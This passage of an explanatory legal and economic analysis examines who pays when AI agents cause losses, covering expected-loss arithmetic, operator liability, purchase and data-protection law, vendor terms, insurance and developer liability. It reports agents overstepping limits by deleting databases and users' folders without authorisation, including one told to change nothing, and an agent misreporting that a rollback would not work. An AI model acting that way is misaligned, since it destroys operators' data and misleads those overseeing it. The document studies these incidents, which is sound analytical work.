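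Separate backups limit the damage from mistakes but don't make them less frequent. They also can't undo a payment or an email that has already gone out. Railway's 48-hour deletion delay has a similar effect and needs no effort from the customer, but someone who deletes data for a good reason, such as privacy, may want it gone at once.

### A simple model of expected loss

All these measures fit into one formula:

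expected loss = number of actions × rate of harmful actions × average loss × share not recovered

Developers mainly influence how often an agent's actions cause harm. Application makers also influence this rate by adding confirmation steps, and operators control how many actions the agent takes. Narrow credentials reduce both the rate and the average loss before any recovery. Backups reduce the share of that loss that is not recovered.

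Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator's agent takes 10,000 actions a year, that one in 100,000 is harmful, that each harmful action does £20,000 of damage, and that the operator fails to recover a quarter of it. The operator's expected loss is 10,000 × 0.00001 × £20,000 × 0.25, or £500 a year. The operator should expect one harmful action every ten years and has about a 90% chance of getting through any given year without one, so it could easily conclude from experience that the agent is safe.

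Suppose a million operators are in the same position. Together they suffer 100,000 harmful actions and lose £500 million a year. If the developer halves the rate of harmful actions, each operator saves £250, which few would notice, but together they save £250 million. Better backups could save £400 million by cutting the share not recovered from 25% to 5%. But each operator would have to set them up to save £400 a year, and many would not bother. A cloud provider can make such a change for all its customers at once, as Railway did with its delay, so developers are not the only companies whose changes reach many operators.

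Real rates are hard to put into the formula. The nearest published figure is probably OpenAI's severe-flag rate of 0.063% for Astra. A company that gave Astra 10,000 similar tasks a year would get about six severe flags, compared with 13 or 14 with Sol. But a task can contain dozens of actions, and a flag doesn't necessarily mean a loss. The figure also comes from OpenAI's own engineering work, and OpenAI warns against treating it as a measure of safety outside the company.

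The factors in the formula also affect each other. If a safer model halves the rate but operators respond by giving their agents three times as much work, the total loss rises by 50%.

The second is that multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the same operators are careless in several ways. Suppose a careless tenth of operators have a harmful-action rate of 5.5 in 100,000 and fail to recover 70% of the damage, while the rest have a rate of 0.5 in 100,000 and fail to recover 20%. The averages are the same as before, but the expected loss per operator is now £950 instead of £500, and the careless tenth account for about four-fifths of it. PocketOS would have been in that tenth because its token had too many permissions and its backup was out of date, although its founder thought he had done what the vendors recommended. Techzine describes the tools he used as standard in software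 development.

### One flaw, many operators

So far the example has treated harmful actions as independent. If they were, the yearly total across a million operators would almost always be within 1% of 100,000. But operators who use the same model share its flaws. Suppose a new version mishandles a common clean-up command, and one operator in 500 runs into the problem in the first week. That adds 2,000 harmful actions, which roughly doubles the week's losses. Each affected operator sees only one deletion, which looks like bad luck or a mistake in its own settings, and the rest notice nothing.

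GPT-5.6 had a flaw of this kind. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes how the model would try to change $HOME, the setting that gives the location of a user's personal folder, and accidentally wipe the whole folder. The deletions happened to people who had turned on full access and were running the model without a sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits what it can touch. Two software developers complained publicly about files they could not recover. OpenAI then confirmed "a handful" of cases and called them an honest mistake by the model. It revised its documentation to steer users towards safer settings and said it was adding safeguards.

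The permissions users granted were part of the cause, as at PocketOS, and keeping the sandbox on would have prevented the losses. But each victim knew only about their own lost folder, while OpenAI could compare reports from different customers. Its system card had also already documented the model's tendency to take destructive actions instead of asking. With Astra, the company began monitoring all use of the model with tools, including by outside customers, so it may now be able to spot a repeated error before the affected users do.

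## When does the operator pay?

Whatever caused the mishap, the law usually looks first to the operator to pay, because it treats an agent's actions as those of the person or company that put the agent to work. An operator may therefore owe money to a customer the agent misled, an airline that sold the agent tickets, or people whose data the agent deleted. When the operator is itself the victim, it usually cannot recover the loss from anyone else.

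### Blaming the software

The best-known case involves a chatbot rather than an agent. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the reply linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the discount.

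In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for it as it would be for any other page. The separate-entity theory was Rivers's reading of an argument that the airline never explained, although The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026) attributes the theory to Air Canada.

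Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which is liability for a careless false statement. To hold the airline liable, Rivers had to attribute the reply to it and also find that it owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the reply and lost money as a result. The duty came from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer.

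Suppose the conference company's booking agent cancels a stranger's hotel room. The company could not defend itself by blaming the agent. But the stranger has never dealt with the company, and her extra hotel bill is pure economic loss, so she might fail to establish a duty of care. A delegate who had paid the company for a room and lost it in the same way would have a much easier claim, probably for breach of contract.

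Other courts do not have to follow *Moffatt*. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, as Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me* points out, and Air Canada did not tell it how the chatbot worked. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. An agent that chooses its own actions is less like those tools, and its operator could argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

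*Law at the Speed of AI* has a good answer to that argument. Negligence requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. Given the published incidents of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions, an operator ought to know that this kind of harm can occur. After the PocketOS incident, a company that leaves a powerful token where its agent can read it will struggle to argue that a deletion was unforeseeable. An operator that limited the agent's permissions and kept backups might still escape a negligence claim.

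US courts will probably also consider whether the operator is liable. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects them to ask whether the deployer authorised the agent's conduct, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). California's AB 316 already bars defendants from blaming the AI.

### Instructions, permissions and records

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He objected to describing agents as if they had wills of their own and could "break loose". In the longest published extract of his remarks, in WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026), he compares an agent to a hammer and holds the man who swung it responsible. He argued that AI companies had announced that agents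 had escaped their control, but the audit trails showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it".

That description suits an agent that attacks a website because someone told it to, but it suits mishaps less well. Nobody told PocketOS's agent to delete anything, and Lemkin's agent had been told to change nothing. If people were responsible only for what they told an agent to do, nobody would be responsible for either deletion. The hammer comparison works for mishaps only if wielding an agent includes deciding what it can access.

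In *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Hennis (2026) divides responsibility in roughly this way. In his example, a sales team lets an agent edit its customer records and asks it to merge duplicates, but the agent merges the records of two different customers. The developer is responsible for the merging method if it was faulty, while the team is responsible for giving the agent that access without a review step and for using an untested instruction.

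Ferguson's remarks are not law, and it is unclear how far he meant them to apply to operators. Hennis notes that Reuters took them to be about developers who instruct agents. Ferguson also suggested that the FTC's powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers, and the agency has since opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. But Brinsa points to Ferguson's 2024 dissent in the case of Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that the provider of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law.

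In practice, operators need to keep records. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, concludes that companies will need logs nobody can alter, showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the software enforced. He calls this a de facto federal standard. A conference appearance is limited evidence for that claim, but the logs would be useful in any dispute.

An investigator of the PocketOS incident would need logs of the agent's instructions, permissions and actions. The instructions alone would show a routine job in a test environment, which makes the agent look entirely to blame. But the permissions would show that its token had far more power than the job needed, which makes the company look careless. Such records can also hurt the operator that keeps them. Grigorev's would show that the agent announced its "destroy" command and that he let it go ahead. An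 operator that keeps no logs avoids creating that evidence, but cannot easily prove that a vendor's safeguard failed.

### Forty flights instead of four

Purchases have their own rules, and in the US many of them are older than AI agents. Suppose a woman there gives an agent her debit card and asks it to buy four plane tickets at $250 each. The agent enters 40 instead of 4, and the airline charges her $10,000 instead of $1,000. She, the airline and her bank can each argue that someone else should bear the extra $9,000.

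The user never agreed to buy forty tickets, but she probably has a contract for them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, is in force in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the Act lets "electronic agents", which include simple automated programs, form contracts. In the version published as the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two such programs can make a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Another part of the Act attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters meant this to include orders placed by the person's software.

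Section 10 of the Act deals with errors, and offers her three possible ways out:

1. The buyer and seller may have agreed on a security procedure. If one of them follows it, the other does not, and the procedure would have caught the error, the one who followed it can cancel. The drafters' example is close to this case: a buyer's computer changes an order for 100 widgets into an order for 1,000.
2. An individual can cancel after making a mistake in dealing with the seller's automated system, if that system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from it.
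3. Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake and the terms of the contract apply.

The security-procedure rule helps her only if she and the airline had agreed on a security procedure. Such agreements could become common if shopping agents start sending sellers a signed record of what the customer authorised. If the airline had agreed to check a record that set a limit of four tickets but sold forty, the airline would be the party that failed to follow the procedure.

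The rule for individuals looks more promising, but its standard wording covers an error "made by the individual", and here her agent made the error. Nevada's version, given in Public.Law's *NRS 719.270*, omits those words, so it arguably covers errors by a person's own agent. Even in Nevada, she would have to show that the airline's website gave her no chance to correct the order, and most booking sites display a summary before payment. She could reply that only the agent saw the summary. A court could go either way, because the drafters were thinking of a person at a screen.

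Under the ordinary law of mistake, a buyer who alone was mistaken has a better case for getting out of the contract if the seller had reason to know of the mistake. The airline arguably should have noticed if the agent entered the same four names ten times, but it probably had no reason to suspect anything if the agent made up 36 plausible passengers.

The airline, as the merchant, received a valid order with the right card details and could not see that the customer had asked her agent for four seats. It may have turned away other customers while it held the seats. But if she complains an hour later and the flight is months away, it can probably resell them at little cost. Many airlines let customers cancel within a day of booking, so the quickest solution is likely to be a refund under the airline's policy, if she notices the mistake in time.

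She might ask her bank to treat the payment as unauthorised. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits what a consumer loses to such payments. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces the definition, under which a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer started it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", unless she had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. An access device is a card, code or other means of access to the account, according to the definition published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator.

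Her bank could refuse the claim on two grounds. If an agent is a tool and not a "person", she made the payment herself. If the agent, or the company behind it, does count as another person, she gave that person her card. The official commentary on the regulation makes consumers liable when a relative or colleague who has their card spends more than they allowed, and an agent that buys too many tickets looks much the same. She also received the tickets she paid for, even if she has no use for 36 of them.

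A consumer may get her money back if a criminal tricks her into handing over her card details, but not if a legitimate agent makes an honest mistake with them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains that banks could plausibly argue from the regulation's wording that someone tricked into sharing card details had "furnished" them. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* reject that argument where a third party obtained the details by fraud. It is less clear what happens if a fake website tricks the agent rather than the consumer.

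The company that supplies the agent might have its own duties under Regulation E. The CFPB treats a company as a "financial institution" if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. A company that gave its agent a wallet or virtual card in the customer's name might therefore have to investigate disputed payments as a bank does. A company whose agent only enters the customer's existing card number probably would not.

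She will most likely pay the extra $9,000, less whatever the airline agrees to refund. Different rules would apply if she had used a credit card. If the conference company had made the same purchase for its speakers, it would have even fewer protections, because Regulation E covers consumers' accounts and the Act's special right to cancel belongs to individuals. If instead she orders four tickets correctly and the airline's own agent issues forty, the airline is the operator and will have trouble charging her for its software's mistake.

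### Personal data

A regulator can also act against an operator when nobody has lost money. Under the UK and EU versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and a "processor" handles data on the controller's behalf. A company that connects an agent to its customer records to answer complaints has decided both, so it is normally the controller, and the agent's vendor is at most a processor.

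The newsletter secureagentics argues that if Lemkin had been running a UK financial firm, and the database Replit's agent deleted had held personal data, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, would have pursued his firm rather than Replit. The ICO probably would have started with the firm, but data processors have security duties of their own, so Replit would not necessarily have escaped liability.

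Under the GDPR, accidentally losing or destroying personal data can be a breach even if nobody else sees it. If PocketOS had been subject to the regulation, the loss of its car bookings would probably have counted as a breach. A controller has to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. PocketOS would have spent more than 30 of those hours waiting to hear whether its data was recoverable.

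However, PocketOS might have been only a processor, because the rental firms decided why to collect their customers' details. In that case it would have had to tell the rental firms, and they would have had to report to the regulator. A small car-rental business could then have had to explain a mishap by an agent it had never heard of.

People who suffer damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller. The controller is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible, but that is hard to prove for a company that chose the agent and gave it access. The controller can recover a share of the compensation from a processor that was also at fault, though a small operator might find this expensive to pursue.

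The ICO doubts that this arrangement can last. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, quoted by secureagentics, it asks organisations to "demonstrate dynamic oversight" of their agents, but concedes that making end users responsible for governance is "unlikely to be workable in all cases". It suggests that suppliers may eventually have to build in robust controls before deployment, though for now the operator has to report the breach.

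### What the vendors' terms leave the operator

Operators who want to recover money from a vendor usually have to start with the contract, which the vendor wrote. The AI Downside reports that OpenAI provides its consumer service "as is", without a promise that it will work properly or suit the customer's purpose. OpenAI also excludes indirect and consequential damages, such as profits lost because a system is down. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude the same kinds of damages and cap its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous six months.

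For someone paying $20 a month, that cap is $120. If the woman with forty tickets had used an agent on those terms, it would cover just over 1% of her extra $9,000, and she would first have to show that the vendor was liable. Someone on a free plan could recover at most $100.

Business customers take on more liability. According to secureagentics, Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for deciding whether an output is fit for its purpose, and OpenAI's terms are structured similarly. Anthropic's terms also require customers to indemnify the company, that is, cover its costs, when someone else brings a claim over their use of the outputs. Secureagentics expects application makers such as Replit to disclaim responsibility in much the same way.

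These terms were written for text as much as for actions. A customer can read a draft contract before using it, but PocketOS had no chance to evaluate a deletion that took nine seconds. Making the customer responsible for checking the output works badly when the output is a command that software runs immediately.

An indemnity can make the operator pay even after a victim has successfully sued someone else. If the stranger who lost her hotel room won damages from the developer, an indemnity clause could let the developer recover the money from its customer, the application maker. The application maker could then recover it from the conference company if their contract had a similar clause. The stranger would keep her compensation, but the conference company would bear the loss instead of the developer.

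Such terms do not bind regulators, or third parties such as the stranger, who never accepted them. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look closely at disclaimers by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent. UK and EU consumer law can also invalidate unfair terms, including some that would exclude liability for a company's own carelessness. Businesses get less of this protection, on the assumption that they can negotiate. PocketOS was a business, though a small software company has little power to negotiate with Anthropic.

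### When the operator is the victim

Most of the operators in the well-documented cases lost their own data, so any lawsuit would be theirs to bring against a vendor. Such a suit faces several obstacles. The vendor can invoke its disclaimer and liability cap. It can also argue that the operator contributed to the loss, for example by granting a broad access token or approving the wrong command, and courts in many places reduce damages when the victim was partly at fault. Lost data and interrupted business often count as pure economic loss, so a negligence claim may fail even if the vendor was careless. Hennis notes that the EU's new strict liability for defective software does not cover data used for work.

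Legal costs discourage claims even where the law favours the operator. Grigorev lost a day and a little money, and a lawyer would have cost him more than he could have recovered. The AI Downside adds that AI companies' terms typically require individual arbitration and prevent customers from suing as a group. If a thousand operators each lost $500, each might reasonably decide not to bring a claim, and the vendor would then pay none of the combined $500,000.

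An operator may owe its customers more than it can recover from its vendors. PocketOS's rental firms could have tried to claim under their contracts with it for the bookings they could not honour. Whether PocketOS could pass those claims on to Cursor and Railway would depend on its contracts with them. If it had promised its customers more than these vendors had promised it, PocketOS would have had to pay the difference itself.

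### Insurance

Insurance could cover the difference, but ordinary business policies are poorly suited to agent mishaps. Standard US general liability insurance covers injuries and damage to physical property, which does not include electronic data, so a wiped database is not covered even if the policy has no AI exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. Cyber insurance covers lost data, but many policies focus on attacks, so an operator has to check whether its policy covers a deletion by its own authorised software.

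A few insurers have started to sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. The insurer first assesses how well the system works, so a fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could lead to a payment. This kind of policy suits a gradual decline better than a single disaster, because an agent that deletes one database after 10,000 successful tasks may be performing as well as it ever did. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that also launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard.

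Many of an insurer's customers could lose money at once. If an insurer covered 100,000 of the operators from the earlier example, each with an expected loss of £500 a year after recovery, it would need £50 million a year, plus its costs and profit. But if a flaw in a new model version caused one £5,000 mishap at one operator in twenty, the insurer would owe an extra £25 million within days. It could cap payouts or limit how many customers relied on the same model, though such a limit is hard to set when three developers supply most of the market.

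*Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability for operators would discourage the use of agents if operators had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Insurers could encourage operators to reduce the risk by charging less to those who keep separate backups and narrow credentials. An insurer that has paid a claim can also usually take over the customer's right to sue the vendor. But any limits the customer agreed to still apply, so if the customer accepted a $120 cap on the vendor's liability, the insurer can recover no more than $120.

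## When can the loss be carried back to the developer?

An operator whose contract caps its claim against the vendor at $120 may seek compensation from the developer instead, and so may a third party whom the operator cannot repay. The Trump administration is counting on such claims because it prefers lawsuits to new rules for AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In the same report, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that when an agent does something a person could go to prison for, existing law may hold nobody responsible. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to the law.

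Other scholars think existing law needs less change. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to self-driving cars, where negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools. But most agent mishaps destroy data or cost money rather than injuring people and wrecking property as car crashes do. Claims probably fail more often for that reason than because the software acted autonomously.

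### Negligence

A victim who sues a developer for negligence must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss of a kind the law compensates.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers, as professionals, owe a duty to their customers and may owe one to third parties who use or interact with their products. The stranger who lost her hotel room had neither used nor interacted with the product. US law generally imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, whoever the victim is, but it imposes no equivalent general duty to avoid causing financial loss.

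Foreseeability is easier to prove. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 documented the model's tendency to take destructive actions, so OpenAI could hardly claim that a wiped folder was unforeseeable. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that this general kind of foreseeability helps to establish a duty, but notes that it does not determine how to divide fault among several parties.

A US court might decide whether a developer was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. In the earlier example, a million operators lost a total of £500 million a year, and halving the rate of harmful actions saved £250 million. If the extra training would have cost £50 million, skipping it looks careless. The developer could reply that the safer model would interrupt users more often, and that their lost time should count against the extra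 training.

The victim must then show that a careful developer's model would have spared her data. Models behave partly at random, so rerunning the task with a better model can't settle what would have happened. Failure rates are probably the best substitute. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 severe flags and GPT-6 Astra received 34. Suppose a court accepted that reasonable care would have brought Sol down to Astra's rate, and that each flag was a real loss. Care would then have prevented 39 of the 73 losses, or 53%. A victim normally has to show that care would more likely than not have prevented her loss, so she would narrowly succeed. If care would have prevented only 30 of the 73 losses (41%), every victim would fail, even though the developer's carelessness had caused two-fifths of the damage.

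Herbosch compares the causation problem to medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain whether proper treatment would have helped. Some US courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. Under that approach, a victim with a £20,000 loss and a 41% chance of having avoided it would receive £8,200. But courts have mostly confined the idea to medicine. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose replacing these causation inquiries with strict liability or no-fault compensation schemes.

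### Does the operator's carelessness break the chain?

A developer will often argue that the operator caused the loss by giving the agent too much access. An intervening act can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives the example of a user who jailbreaks a model, tricking it into ignoring its safety training. A jailbreak is deliberate, but PocketOS's founder left a powerful token where the agent could find it and did not know what the token could do.

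Courts are much less willing to excuse a defendant because of someone else's ordinary carelessness if the defendant should have expected it. Developers expect operators to be careless with permissions. Anthropic has published figures on how often people let Claude Code run without approving each action, and OpenAI's products offer a full-access setting. An operator's mistake with permissions is therefore more likely to reduce the developer's share of the damages than to eliminate it.

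The reduction can still be severe. Suppose a startup loses $100,000 and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the startup, 25% on the application maker and 15% on the developer. In some US states the startup could recover $15,000 from the developer. In most states it would recover nothing from anyone, because they bar claims by a plaintiff who bears most of the fault. A third party who bore no fault would recover more, and in some states could collect its whole loss from the developer.

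*Acting with AI* proposes dividing the fault by reading the log of what the user and the agent did, and judging the developer by a "Reasonable Agent" standard that draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan and act. PocketOS's agent would probably fail this standard, since deleting a storage volume was not part of its job in the test environment. But a jury could read the same log and mostly blame whoever left the token there.

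### Is a model a product?

Product liability could spare the victim having to prove carelessness. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that a chatbot classed as a product comes under a well-developed body of law that some call "highly punitive". But US law traditionally treats a product as a tangible thing sold to someone, and an application maker usually pays for access to a model over the internet, which looks more like a service.

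The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. This distinction should help victims of agents, because a command that deletes a database is not much like an expression of ideas. But the ruling did not decide liability, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed it.

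The judge also let a claim continue against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. A component maker is generally liable if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially helped build it into a product and this made the product defective. If Cursor's software lacked a confirmation step, Anthropic would not be liable for that merely because it supplied the model. But if the model failed to follow instructions in every product that used it, the model itself would look defective.

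Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, regards agents as products. At a hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he argued that "if you make that product in a reckless kind of way", you should be responsible for the damage. Victims would then have to prove something worse than ordinary carelessness, which is more than product liability normally requires. LawAI, a legal research institute, asked Congress in 2023 to classify AI systems as products. It also suggested limiting powerful developers' use of indemnities to pass the cost on to their customers.

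### What would count as a defect?

US law recognises three kinds of product defect: in manufacturing, in design, and in instructions or warnings.

In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Someone who lost files to GPT-5.6 Sol could name GPT-5.5 as the alternative. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, and OpenAI found that it took severe unwanted actions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could reply that the two models scored the same when they had to both avoid such actions and complete the task correctly, so the older one was not better overall.

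OpenAI's confirmation policy is a stronger candidate. Its instructions cost little to add and prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions in the company's tests. The developer might blame an application maker for leaving them out, unless it had told its customers that the model no longer needed them. GPT-6 Astra's better results would help a plaintiff less, because US evidence rules generally stop her from using a fix made after her injury to prove that the earlier design was defective. She can still use the fix to show that a safer design was feasible if the developer denies it.

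A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack in a bottle. The plaintiff does not have to propose an alternative design. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers liable more often. But every customer uses the same model, so a court could not find the defect by comparing one copy with the others. It would have to compare the model with what the developer meant to build. OpenAI described the home-folder deletions as an honest mistake by the model, which would help a plaintiff because it suggests that OpenAI did not intend the behaviour.

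A system card that describes destructive behaviour helps victims prove that the developer foresaw the harm, but it also helps the developer argue that it warned people. Few operators read system cards, so that argument may depend on whether warning the application maker was enough.

### Why a deleted database may not count as damage

Even if a court finds that the model was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the deletion, the claim can still fail because of the economic-loss rule. This rule generally prevents people from recovering purely financial losses in negligence or product liability.

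In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), ship operators sued over defective turbines that had damaged only the turbines themselves. The US Supreme Court refused to allow a product liability claim, reasoning that buyers could protect themselves through the contract. The rule also limits claims by people outside the contract who lost only money. When a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes, local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. California's Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims in 2019, partly because it saw no sensible place to draw the line if everyone who had lost money could sue.

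Whether the rule bars a claim for a deleted database depends largely on whether data is property. If an agent controlling a robot burned a company's paper booking ledger, the company could claim for the ledger and probably for the profits it lost as a result. If the agent deleted the same bookings from a server, a court might find no physical damage and award nothing. US courts have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2007), New York's highest court held that a person could sue for conversion, the wrongful taking of property, over electronic records as well as printed ones. But conversion requires an intentional act, and a court need not treat data the same way in a negligence case.

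Winning this point would help PocketOS more than its customers. The rental firms that had no record of their bookings lost income because of damage to a database that PocketOS ran. Courts usually treat such losses as purely economic even when the database owner's loss is not.

One exception is negligent misrepresentation, the basis of Moffatt's claim against Air Canada. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. If he had believed it and paid someone to rebuild the database, he might have had a claim for the false statement, even if he had none for the deletion. But that claim would have been against Replit, not the model's developer, because Replit's product made the statement to Replit's customer. Contract law also compensates financial losses, but an operator's contract is often with the application maker, and vendors' terms restrict what the operator can claim.

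The rule also weakens the case for relying on lawsuits to prevent mishaps. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a financial reason to find risks before release. That works only for losses they would have to pay for. If the million operators in the earlier example lost only business data, and courts compensated none of it, a developer that spent £50 million to save them £250 million would not reduce its own liability. It might still spend the money to keep its customers, but most of them would never notice the improvement.

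### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue, as a defence to civil liability, that the system caused the harm autonomously. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes this as a judgment that responsibility should stay with the people and organisations that design, deploy and benefit from AI.

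AB 316 applies to developers and operators alike, so neither Anthropic nor PocketOS could defend against a California claim by blaming the agent. It does not divide the loss between them. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and the victim must still establish a duty, a breach or defect, and a recoverable loss. The law does not classify models as products or change the economic-loss rule.

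The statute may also be easy to get around. A developer barred from arguing that the model acted on its own can still make nearly the same argument by claiming that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. The published record of mishaps rebuts that defence better than the statute does.

### The EU's new product liability law

The EU has settled more of these points by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a claimant can sue the model's developer as well as the application maker.

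The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract, so a $120 cap would not bind the victim. The manufacturer owes the victim full compensation even if a careless third party contributed to the harm, but the victim's own carelessness can reduce the award.

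Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers the destruction or corruption of data unless the data is used for professional purposes. PocketOS would fail on both grounds. The exclusion is broader for data than for physical property, which is excluded only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes. A freelance photographer who used her laptop and contact list for both work and leisure could therefore claim for the laptop but not for the contact list. Someone who can restore lost data from a backup at no cost has no material loss to claim for. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

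All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and have to use the older national law, which may not clearly cover software. National law also determines whether victims can recover for non-material losses such as distress. Models already on sale, such as GPT-6 Astra, probably stay under the old rules until their developers substantially modify them.

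A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have done more for businesses. It would have made causation easier to prove in negligence-type claims involving AI, including claims by companies. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. European businesses that lose data therefore still depend on their contracts and on 27 sets of national tort rules.

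### Hacking law and the problem of intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, appeals to victims because it avoids the economic-loss rule. It defines damage to include harm to the integrity or availability of data. Victims of a violation can sue, normally if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of restoring data. But the law "assumes a human intended the break-in", according to *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

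In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think developers could be liable anyway, and cite two cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge let a claim proceed over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system. One part of the CFAA also requires only recklessness about damage.

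Under these cases, a defendant need not intend the damage but must still intend the access. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send the update. The recklessness provision likewise applies only to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A developer makes no comparable choice when its model happens to enter a database during a customer's routine job.

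Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, would not bring a CFAA charge over recent break-ins by agents. Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, replies that only the company behind the first such incident could plead ignorance. Alston & Bird add that courts can treat wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding the truth) as knowledge. These are good arguments against a company that ignores repeated warnings about one particular behaviour. They are weaker for ordinary mishaps, because a developer can know that some sessions in a million will go wrong without knowing that a particular agent is entering a particular system.

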